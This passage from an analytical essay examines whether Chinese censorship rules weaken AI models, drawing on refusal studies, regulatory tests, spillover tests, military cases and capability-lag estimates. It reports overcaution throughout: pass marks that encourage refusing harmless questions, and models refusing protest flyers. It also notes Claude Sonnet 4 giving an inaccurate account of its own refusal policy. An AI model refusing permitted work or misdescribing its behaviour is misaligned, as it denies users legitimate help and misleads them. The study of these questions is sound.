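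Some press accounts get these figures wrong. In the 2025 standard, the 5% limit on refusals applies only to questions the model ought to answer. These include questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything political. A 2024 *Financial Times* report, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, applies the limit to all questions. The often-repeated figure of 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the standard's minimum, came from people who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024, according to Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. Regulators may have asked for more than the written rules require, or they may have reduced their demands since.

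The 90% pass mark is in the main text of the standard, but most of the other numbers are in an appendix labeled "for reference." CSET, which translated the document, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, treats the standard as more than advice because companies need the regulator's approval to launch.

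The pass marks give companies a reason to make their models refuse too much. A tester may draw as few as 300 of the questions that the model should refuse. A model that refuses 95% of such questions on average has only a slightly better than even chance of passing, while one that refuses 97% passes about 98% of the time. A careful company will therefore aim well above 95%, and its model will probably refuse some harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones. The limit on needless refusals should prevent this, but companies most likely write the harmless test questions themselves and can choose easy ones.

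The standard also affects what a model learns. The 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter, so a company has to train the model itself to give acceptable answers. The company also has to sample every source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy." If 6% of a foreign news site's million pages break the rules, the company must give up the other 940,000 too. If only 4% do, it can filter those out and keep the rest. Programming guides and physics papers rarely contain political content, so this rule probably removes much more knowledge of current affairs than of engineering.

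Regulators check whether AI companies follow the rules. After an enforcement campaign in 2025, they reported that the AI company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources, according to Pan and Xu.

### Staff and delay

In the Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*, an account of the 2024 reviews, an employee of one AI company said that passing took several months. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) reports that the regulator was then reviewing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI. A small industry now prepares chatbots for the tests, according to TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*.

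A delay like this does limited harm. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months and then waits three months for approval. Its public chatbot is always three months older than it needs to be, so the company loses revenue and user feedback. But its researchers can start on the next model while they wait, so the company doesn't fall further behind each year unless the reviews get longer.

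The reviews haven't kept many products off the market either. In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu counted 40 approved models and applications in early 2024. CEIAS reports that companies had registered 611 AI services by November 2025.

There is little evidence on how many people AI developers assign to censorship. Yu found that DeepSeek had set up a twenty-person group to write safety test cases, which covered other risks as well as sensitive topics. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports that the developer MiniMax told investors it outsources content moderation. Batke and Edelson describe more than 3,000 Chinese companies that exist only to provide censorship workers to other firms. Most of that industry developed around social media, so its size is weak evidence of what AI developers spend.

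Twenty people would be a fifth of the staff at a start-up with 100 employees but hardly noticeable at a company like ByteDance. If the cost of the rules slows innovation, it probably does so by discouraging small companies. Legal risk may also discourage them. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that the developer Zhipu warned investors it could not be sure regulators would always find it in compliance, and that violations could have serious legal and financial consequences.

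Chinese officials seem to believe that control can hold back the technology industry. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022, followed by a looser period until early 2025 in which the government tried to revive growth. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that some officials hesitate to regulate AI too heavily because they fear China will fall behind. The government can therefore ease its controls when it sees a danger to the industry, which makes a large and growing loss less likely.

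### What the models won't say about China

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events that censors had removed from social media. They asked most models the questions in 100 separate conversations to allow for random variation.

When Pan and Xu asked the questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The other five models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even with refusals excluded. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models whose accuracy was measured. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within that range, at about 8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the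 imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

These failures seem to come from deliberate training after the models had learned the facts. Weak technology seems an unlikely cause, because the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. Missing training data can't explain most of the failures either. If the banned facts had just been missing from Chinese text, the models should have done much better in English, but the language of the questions made less difference than the model's country of origin.

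ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only one of the four Chinese models released before the Interim Measures took effect. This fits the idea that the rules made the others refuse more, but ChatGLM also came from an academic group, which may have cared less about censorship. Pan and Xu say that they observed the models at particular times and did not establish that regulation caused the refusals. Most of the models they tested date from 2023.

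Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. Across ten models, the average gap in refusals between Chinese and American developers depended on which models they included. They got a clearer result by giving each model the same request and changing only the place. Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign country or an invented one, which general caution about politics alone would not explain.

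The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to organize people than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was a peaceful pro-government demonstration. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors have often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could mobilize people. But the models were less selective than those censors and also refused some requests for criticism unrelated to organizing people.

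Refusals may become a worse measure of censorship over time. A count of refusals would miss a model that calls the famous photograph of a man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square a picture of a military parade. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that can interpret images as well as text. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while answers that promoted the government's account of events increased. The newer models were slightly larger and one had a different design, so some of the change may come from better general ability. But the official standard also encourages this shift, since it penalizes a model both for refusing ordinary questions about China and for giving unacceptable answers.

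### American models refuse too

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, asked ten models from American and Chinese companies to write protest flyers and satirical poems about political leaders and governments. The requests covered five countries that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the freer places. The table shows seven of the ten models.

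| Model | Refusals about freer places | Refusals about restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

On this test, DeepSeek's models behaved much like Google's and Meta's, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than they did. Claude wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping. In some refusals it said it did not target any political leader, but its other answers contradicted this.

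This result is compatible with Pan and Xu's because the two tests measured different things. American models often refused to write a protest flyer, but they almost always answered factual questions about Chinese politics. A user could learn what happened to Liu Xiaobo from an American model but might not from a Chinese one.

The Board could not determine why the American models refused. The models may have learned from text that describes such criticism as illegal, or their developers may have trained them to avoid endangering users. State media in the training data may also have influenced them, since it affects what these models say about China in Chinese. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, points out that neither the Board's test nor the research on state media shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. For a user who wants a flyer, a company's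 own caution can have the same effect as state censorship.

The Board's findings also suggest that refusals are a poor sign of technical weakness, because several of the models that refused were among their developers' most capable at the time. Training a model to avoid certain political requests evidently doesn't stop it from being good at other work.

### When censorship affects other subjects

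Censorship could still make a model less useful if it spread beyond the banned subjects. In a small example that Pan and Xu found, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

In April 2026 CEIAS tested this kind of spillover more systematically. It put the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities to four Chinese models: DeepSeek V3.2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5. The questions ranged from food and geography to press freedom and the war in Ukraine. Claude scored each answer by how far content about China had displaced content about the country in the question.

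About a third of Kimi's answers on sensitive subjects, and about a quarter of DeepSeek's, shifted to official Chinese messages. When CEIAS asked Kimi how Australia views the international order, the answer soon moved on to China's peaceful development under the leadership of the Communist Party. The problem depended on the subject of the question but not on whether the country was friendly to China. On the ten most sensitive subjects, it was much worse in Mandarin for every model except Qwen.

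| Model | Answers with substantial Chinese official content, in English | In Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |

A diplomat or journalist who relied on these models could get useless answers about countries far from China. An engineer would have much less trouble, because all four models gave clear answers on most economic and technological subjects. Taiwan was the exception, and even a question about its national cuisine could produce a statement that the island belongs to China.

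CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and included no American model for comparison, though an American model seems very unlikely to answer a question about Australia by praising China's ruling party. CEIAS also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes questions to different hosts. Some hosts may add their own instructions, so someone who runs the models directly could get different percentages.

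The American security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied irrelevant details about the customer. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 produced code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the instructions contained no such details, and 27.2% of the time when CrowdStrike told it that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

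The Tibet figure alone isn't strong evidence. CrowdStrike gave R1 each task five times with each description, so the figure represents 68 flawed programs out of 250, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. If the normal rate also came from 250 programs, chance would produce a gap this large in about 3% of comparisons. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of descriptions, so three or four such gaps could appear by chance. The wider pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. There is also some uncertainty in the scores, because they came from an AI judge with 91% accuracy.

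R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Sometimes it produced a detailed plan for the program and then declined to help. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without any outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the model's own parameters. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *R1dacted* that both the downloadable version of R1 and DeepSeek's online service are censored.

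CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek meant to make the code less secure. It suggests that political training may have taught R1 to associate certain names with something bad, and that this affected the code it wrote. If this plausible but untested explanation is right, political training can damage a model's unrelated skills, but only when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive subject. Few Chinese companies describe their customers as Uyghurs or Falun Gong members when they ask for a program, so the harm to Chinese industry is probably very small. Foreign users have more reason to worry, because they can't know every word that might have this effect.

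### General ability

Differences in chips and funding could explain why Chinese models are somewhat behind the best American ones, so a better test compares a censored model with a less censored version of the same model.

In 2024, Yu asked Chinese models the same questions on their official Chinese platforms and on Hugging Face, a foreign site for sharing models, where controls were looser. Censorship made some political answers worse. Asked in English whether China has the rule of law, Alibaba's model gave a sensible answer on Hugging Face, but on the Chinese platform it wrote about "the rule of Frosty." On less sensitive questions, the best Chinese models came close to GPT-4, and all four models Yu tested could criticize China's industrial policy for semiconductors.

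In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 about 646 topics from articles that Chinese censors had removed. In 72 cases, R1 mentioned the topic in its reasoning but left all the key words out of its final answer. It was strictest on legal institutions, politics and history. They found no censorship on the 22 topics in technology and science. That sample is too small to rule out occasional censorship, but it suggests that the restrictions rarely reach technical subjects.

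The American company Perplexity provided the most direct test by retraining DeepSeek's R1 to answer the questions it had avoided. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that the full-size retrained model performed as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning. The detailed scores in *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* come from two smaller models based on Meta's Llama, one trained on outputs from the original R1 and the other on outputs from Perplexity's version.

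| Test | Learned from the original R1 | Learned from the retrained R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship on Chinese topics (lower is better) | 80.53 | 0.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 70 | 70 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 94.5 | 94.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 88.52 | 88.40 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 84.55 | 84.83 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 65.2 | 65.05 |

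The censorship almost disappeared, and none of the other scores in the table changed by more than 0.3 points. The average on Perplexity's internal tests rose slightly, from 47.64 to 48.4. If political training had weakened R1's mathematics or science, removing its effects should have raised those scores. A model that already gets 94.5% on a test can't gain much, but the scores on AIME and GPQA could have risen a lot and didn't.

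Retraining can make a model slightly worse at things it already knows, which could have offset a small gain from removing the censorship. It is unlikely to have offset a large gain on every test. The results are therefore good evidence that censorship during post-training did little or no harm to R1's technical ability. They also fit the rest of the evidence, since R1 avoided a fairly narrow set of political subjects and almost none of its technical work depends on them.

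### Missing text and missing research

Perplexity's experiment can't show whether censored pre-training data made R1 worse. Both versions of the full-size model went through the same pre-training at DeepSeek, so any damage from missing text would affect them equally and wouldn't appear in the comparison. The smaller models are even less useful for this question because they were pre-trained by Meta, which doesn't have to follow Chinese rules on training data.

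Retraining a model on a few thousand good answers about Tiananmen Square or Taiwan can't replace everything it might have learned from an uncensored Chinese internet, such as frank accounts of industrial accidents and bad investments. Standard math and science tests probably wouldn't show the difference.

R1 performed about as well as the leading American models of early 2025 on many tests, which puts a rough limit on how much damage any missing text could have done. Chinese developers can also make up for some missing Chinese text with foreign text. The official standard allows this but requires a "reasonable" combination of domestic and foreign sources. Research on censorship software shows the same dependence on open countries. Foreign text helps a model learn physics much more than it helps it learn about local events in China, such as what went wrong at a factory in Henan.

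Tests of finished models also leave out the projects that nobody started. A Chinese researcher might avoid building a tool that summarizes public complaints, compares news reports or simulates an election, because the results could be politically dangerous. A start-up might choose industrial software over a chatbot to avoid the reviews. Some of these choices could help Chinese manufacturing by moving talent into it. To measure such choices, researchers would have to compare the projects of Chinese AI developers with those of similar developers in Taiwan or Singapore, as the studies of Google's removal did for inventors and economists.

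## Evidence from armed forces and information conflict

Local officials in China sometimes hide bad news from Beijing because they fear punishment, and army officers may hide it from their generals for the same reason. In a war, a general who doesn't know that an attack has failed may keep sending troops into it.

### Bad news in the chain of command

Even mild fear greatly reduces the chance that a report gets through when it has to pass through several people. In a hypothetical example, news of a serious fault must pass through five officers. If each has a 90% chance of passing it on, it reaches the top 0.9^5 ≈ 59% of the time. If fear lowers each officer's chance to 70%, that falls to 0.7^5 ≈ 17%. A newspaper with a 30% chance of discovering the fault independently would raise the chance that the news reaches the top from 17% to about 42%.

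Some dictatorships fight well, and the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge explained why in *The Dictator's Army* (2015). Rulers who fear a coup promote officers for loyalty, restrict training, centralize command and discourage officers from sharing information. These measures help prevent coups but make the army less effective in battle. A ruler who fears a foreign army more than his own has reason to do the opposite. North Vietnam's government censored heavily but had little to fear from its officers, and its army was much better at complex operations than most of South Vietnam's.

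Talmadge's most useful case is Iraq during its war with Iran in the 1980s, because the ruler stayed the same. Saddam Hussein kept his officers under tight control until serious defeats in 1986, then let some units, mainly in the Republican Guard, train realistically under more competent commanders. In April 1988 Iraqi forces took about two days to recapture the Faw peninsula, which Iran had held for two years. The Iraqis also had nerve gas and American intelligence, so better command doesn't explain the whole victory. But Saddam never freed the press, which suggests that a state can censor its citizens and still let its officers speak more frankly.

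Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine shows how mistakes can go uncorrected when hardly anyone can question a plan. Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022) described the plan in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, a report for RUSI, a British defense think tank. Russia expected the invasion to take ten days and had no fallback plan. Some senior officers on the General Staff learned of the decision only days beforehand, and many units got their orders only hours before the attack, so people who might have spotted the mistakes had no chance to do so.

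The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that polls conducted for the FSB, Russia's security service, had found that a large majority of Ukrainians would see Russian troops as occupiers. FSB officers still told the Kremlin that Ukraine's government would fall quickly. It isn't clear how much of the polling reached Vladimir Putin, or whether he would have believed it. American officials, who had no reason to fear Putin, also thought Kyiv might fall within days, so part of the error was ordinary misjudgment.

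Russia's army later improved, especially in its use of drones. Battlefield defeats are hard to hide for long, as a failed Soviet bomb test would have been. Russia also tolerated some nationalist bloggers who criticized its generals, though it imprisoned one of the best known, Igor Girkin.

Democracies distort military reports too. American commanders gave optimistic accounts of the war in Afghanistan for years, and the Washington Post needed a three-year legal fight to get government interviews that contradicted them. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, two months after a leaked assessment from the agency contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. The Pentagon gave no detailed explanation, but other analysts may well have taken the dismissal as a warning.

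### Language models in the Chinese army

China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so nobody knows how honestly its commanders would report from one, but its military researchers publish their views on language models. In *Artificial Eyes*, Haver (2025) reviewed articles, patents and purchasing records from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the Chinese defense industry. The PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models within months of their release in early 2025. A state-owned weapons institute also patented a way to train a Chinese model on intelligence from sources including spies, intercepted signals and satellites.

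Many of the problems that PLA researchers describe would be familiar in any army. In 2024, some researchers concluded that the output of existing models contained too many invented facts for direct use in analyzing public information. Others complained that they had too little specialized text for training and that secrecy rules made it hard to use classified documents. American developers face the same conflict between secrecy and the need for training data. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues write in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that many PLA decision-makers are beginning to recognize that AI may create weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Chinese officers can evidently publish criticism of the technology, even if not of the Party's control of the army.

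The political requirements are unique to China. Researchers at a Chinese police university warned in 2024 that ChatGPT could weaken the Party's ideological leadership of intelligence work, partly by spreading "ideological neutrality." But intelligence analysts need to be neutral, and Haver warns that models trained to follow Party ideology, or on biased reports, could make PLA intelligence less objective.

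Nobody outside China has documented a wrong intelligence estimate caused by a censored AI model. In tests, public Chinese models answered most technical questions clearly but inserted official statements about Taiwan, which suggests where such an error might occur. A model like that could probably still identify a ship in a satellite photograph. It would be much less reliable if a commander asked whether people in Taiwan would resist an invasion, the kind of question Russia got wrong about Ukraine.

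The PLA can avoid some of these problems by using foreign models. Its patents refer to Meta's Llama and several other American models. OODA Loop's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* summarizes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained their own systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. China's rules for public chatbots also don't cover models that only the army uses. The PLA could therefore reduce the risk from political training if its leaders wanted frank answers. It is still unclear how much the PLA relies on any of these tools, and Haver cautions that the companies selling them have reason to exaggerate how well they work.

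### Civilian companies and military work

A closed state may find it easier to get civilian companies to work for its army. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, and Google let its contract lapse. Chinese engineers would risk a great deal by organizing a similar campaign. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* finds that the PLA has adopted prototyping and rapid purchasing, which should help it use civilian inventions.

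But other companies took over Maven after Google withdrew. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify its most important targets in the 2026 war. The PLA didn't need to force DeepSeek to cooperate, because anyone can download the company's models. CSET also finds that the PLA wants advanced American-designed chips, which China's government can't order its own companies to supply until they can make equally good ones. Censorship helps a government suppress protests by employees, but the power to direct companies comes mainly from one-party rule and industrial policy.

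### Exposure to foreign influence

*Strengths Become Vulnerabilities* (2018), by Jack Goldsmith and Stuart Russell, makes the main case that openness is a weakness in information conflict. They argue that free speech, privacy, the rule of law and lightly regulated technology companies leave the United States open to attacks that authoritarian rivals can more easily block at home. In 2016, for example, Russian hackers stole Democratic Party emails and had them published, and American newspapers reported on them for months. The same year, leaked documents revealed offshore companies linked to relatives of Chinese leaders, and China's censors removed the story. Goldsmith and Russell do not claim that the United States loses more from its openness than it gains.

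China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants to exploit this weakness. Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) told a US congressional commission that generative AI could help the PLA deter the United States from defending Taiwan and weaken both countries' will to fight. The Jamestown Foundation reports that experts at the PLA's Academy of Military Science have discussed using generative AI to undermine an enemy's morale.

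The best evidence suggests that past campaigns changed few minds. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues linked a survey of about 1,500 Americans to the posts they could have seen on Twitter during the 2016 election. 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to Russian accounts, and most of those heavily exposed were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. However, they studied only one platform and did not measure the effect of the stolen emails.

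Chatbots may be more persuasive. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues report an experiment before the 2024 US election in which volunteers talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was around ten points. The participants had agreed to talk about politics, whereas a foreign government would have to attract people without revealing who it was. Even so, the older findings may understate what a campaign could do now.

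A campaign can also do damage without changing many votes. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu, and suggested Russian involvement. The country had to hold the election again, although the campaign's effect on voters remains unknown and Romanian journalists traced part of it to a domestic party.

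At least one Chinese influence campaign has targeted an industry instead of an election. In 2022 the American security company Mandiant exposed fake accounts that posed as local residents and criticized a planned rare-earth processing plant in Texas. The posts attracted little attention. Taiwan has faced Chinese influence operations for many years and still makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so an open country can evidently be very exposed to propaganda and remain at the technological frontier.

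### The school in Minab

A free press also does not guarantee that an army will act on accurate information. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, in southern Iran. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Twenty-five US senators cited reports of at least 175 deaths in a letter posted by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).

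The school stood next to an Iranian naval base and had once been part of it. On March 11 The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Officers had set the missile's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to press reports cited in the senators' letter, an analyst had noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the note in a tool not connected to the official target database. Nobody corrected the database in several later reviews. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the database dates from the 1980s and its replacement is years late.

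The targeting software also contained warnings that the intelligence was old. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored these warnings for "expediency," according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

AI's role is disputed. O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the causes given in press reports. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame the people who compiled the target lists and say AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. The database error predated the war, so AI did not create it. But Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left people little time to check each one. It is unclear whether commanders carried out an optional review of the intelligence behind the target.

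The failure resembles those of closed states in that an analyst had the right information but it never reached the people who needed it. But the known causes were haste and a badly designed computer system, not fear of punishment.

Public scrutiny quickly changed what people knew. On March 7 Trump said that Iran had carried out the strike. Lowell reports in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that this claim came from an early intelligence assessment that was almost immediately dismissed. The next day, the investigative group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of an American-made Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, according to ProPublica. The Times published the preliminary finding three days later.

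Scrutiny has so far changed much less inside the Pentagon. Investigators submitted their findings in April, but the Pentagon had still not released them by late November. An official told CNN that the delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years. In June a Senate committee approved a bill that would withhold 75% of Hegseth's travel budget until it received the Minab investigation and three others, according to Military Times (2026). The Pentagon's center for protecting civilians shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and officials told The Intercept (2026) that it could not investigate major incidents such as this one. Congress's auditors had criticized the target database in 2020, but it was not replaced in time.

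In January 2020, Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people. The government denied it for three days, then admitted it after foreign officials and journalists had produced evidence. By comparison, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame for the Minab strike more than 120 days later.

### From single wars to a general rule

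Known failures are a biased sample. We know about the analyst's note in Minab because American officials talked to reporters, while a similar Chinese mistake might stay secret for decades. Counting known mistakes would therefore make censoring armies look better than they are. There is also a bias in the other direction, because writers favor dramatic cases, and a dictator who received an accurate report and canceled a foolish invasion would attract little attention.

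Comparisons of many wars avoid this problem but have others. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found in *Democracies at War* (2002) that since the early 19th century democracies had won 93% of the wars they started, compared with about 60% for dictatorships. They thought open debate helped democracies avoid wars they would lose. Alexander Downes reanalyzed the data in 2009, counting draws as well as wins and losses, and found no significant advantage for democracies. Neither study measured censorship or how well armies used new technology.

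The individual cases help explain how information gets lost, but they are weaker evidence of how often it happens. Talmadge's account of Iraq is the most informative, because the army changed while the ruler and his censorship did not. It suggests that letting officers tell their commanders the truth matters more to an army than letting newspapers criticize the government. A censoring state can let officers speak candidly, but a ruler who fears his generals may be unwilling to.

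## Comparisons of national performance

Chinese and American companies release competing AI models every few weeks. These releases allow more frequent comparisons than major wars, which are too rare to settle the argument. In 2023 and 2024, several commentators predicted that censorship would hold the Chinese models back, and enough time has passed to check whether they were right.

### The forecasts

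In a 2023 South China Morning Post article, *How censorship in China could hold back its quest for AI supremacy*, the economist Stephen Roach argued that language models had overturned Kai-Fu Lee's case for a Chinese advantage. Because the models depend on information, he predicted that censorship would leave China with "small language models." He accepted that nobody could measure the effect precisely but offered Freedom House's 2022 ratings as a rough indicator. China scored 2 out of 35 for freedom of online content, while the average country scored 20.

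Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, also predicted that Chinese models were unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT," according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. In July 2024, after press reports on the Chinese regulator's tests for chatbots, Axios suggested that the demands of China's political system might do more than American chip controls to turn the AI race in the United States' favor.

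Early Chinese products seemed to support these forecasts. When Baidu introduced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, it showed only recorded demonstrations, and its chief executive admitted that the model was "not perfect." Ernie Bot refused to answer sensitive questions and sometimes restarted the conversation when asked one.

Marianne Lu argued in the South China Morning Post that a shortage of advanced chips and the loss of top researchers to the United States would constrain China more than censorship would. Lu also recalled that President Clinton had compared controlling the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall, but China later managed to control it.

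### What happened next

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave it a combined score of 94.1 points on four tests, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek's R1 followed a month later and alarmed investors so much that the chipmaker Nvidia lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index.

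Xu's forecast therefore failed within two years. Roach's also failed, at least if "small" meant too weak to compete. The suggestion in Axios is harder to judge, because the United States still leads but chips could explain why. Lu's forecast was the most accurate, though partly for the wrong reason. Lu expected China to gain most from specialized industrial models, but the Chinese models that have since impressed the world are general-purpose, and companies that offer them to the Chinese public have to follow the censorship rules.

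The pessimists seem to have confused the share of political speech that China suppresses with the share of useful text it suppresses. A score of 2 out of 35 means that people in China can't freely criticize their government online, but it is a poor guide to how many physics papers or computer programs a Chinese developer can collect, especially from abroad. Some of Ernie's weakness also came from Chinese companies' late start rather than from censorship.

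### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers often express the gap between Chinese and American models as a lag in time. They take a Chinese model's score, look up when an American model first reached it, and count the days between. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights. By December 3, 2026, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The leading American model had 368 points by then.

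Most such estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. This roughly compares China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, and American laboratories may have stronger unreleased models.

Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months, based on how long people take to do the tasks that models can complete.

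The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model at it, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, only matched the best closed models of half a year earlier. British and American government testers had examined an earlier version of Kimi in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

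The American half of that team, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has also produced one of the longest estimates. In the spring of 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the frontier. Its method comes from educational testing. CAISI treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ, and it estimates both from the results so that the chance of success is

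p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It then converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 got 800. The difference multiplies the odds by

3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5,

so on a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The size of the gap depended heavily on the test.

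| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| PortBench (translating software, unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

In DeepSeek's own report, V4 appeared to be only about two months behind. DeepSeek chose the tests for that report, whereas CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American companies to win, but it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure it was running the model properly.

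*How far behind are open models?* found a similar difference across many models. Across 17 tests, open-weight models lagged by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. The lag may be shorter on public tests because some models' training data included the questions. Private tests may also contain more of the long practical tasks that are hardest for open-weight models, in which case the longer lag would reflect a real weakness.

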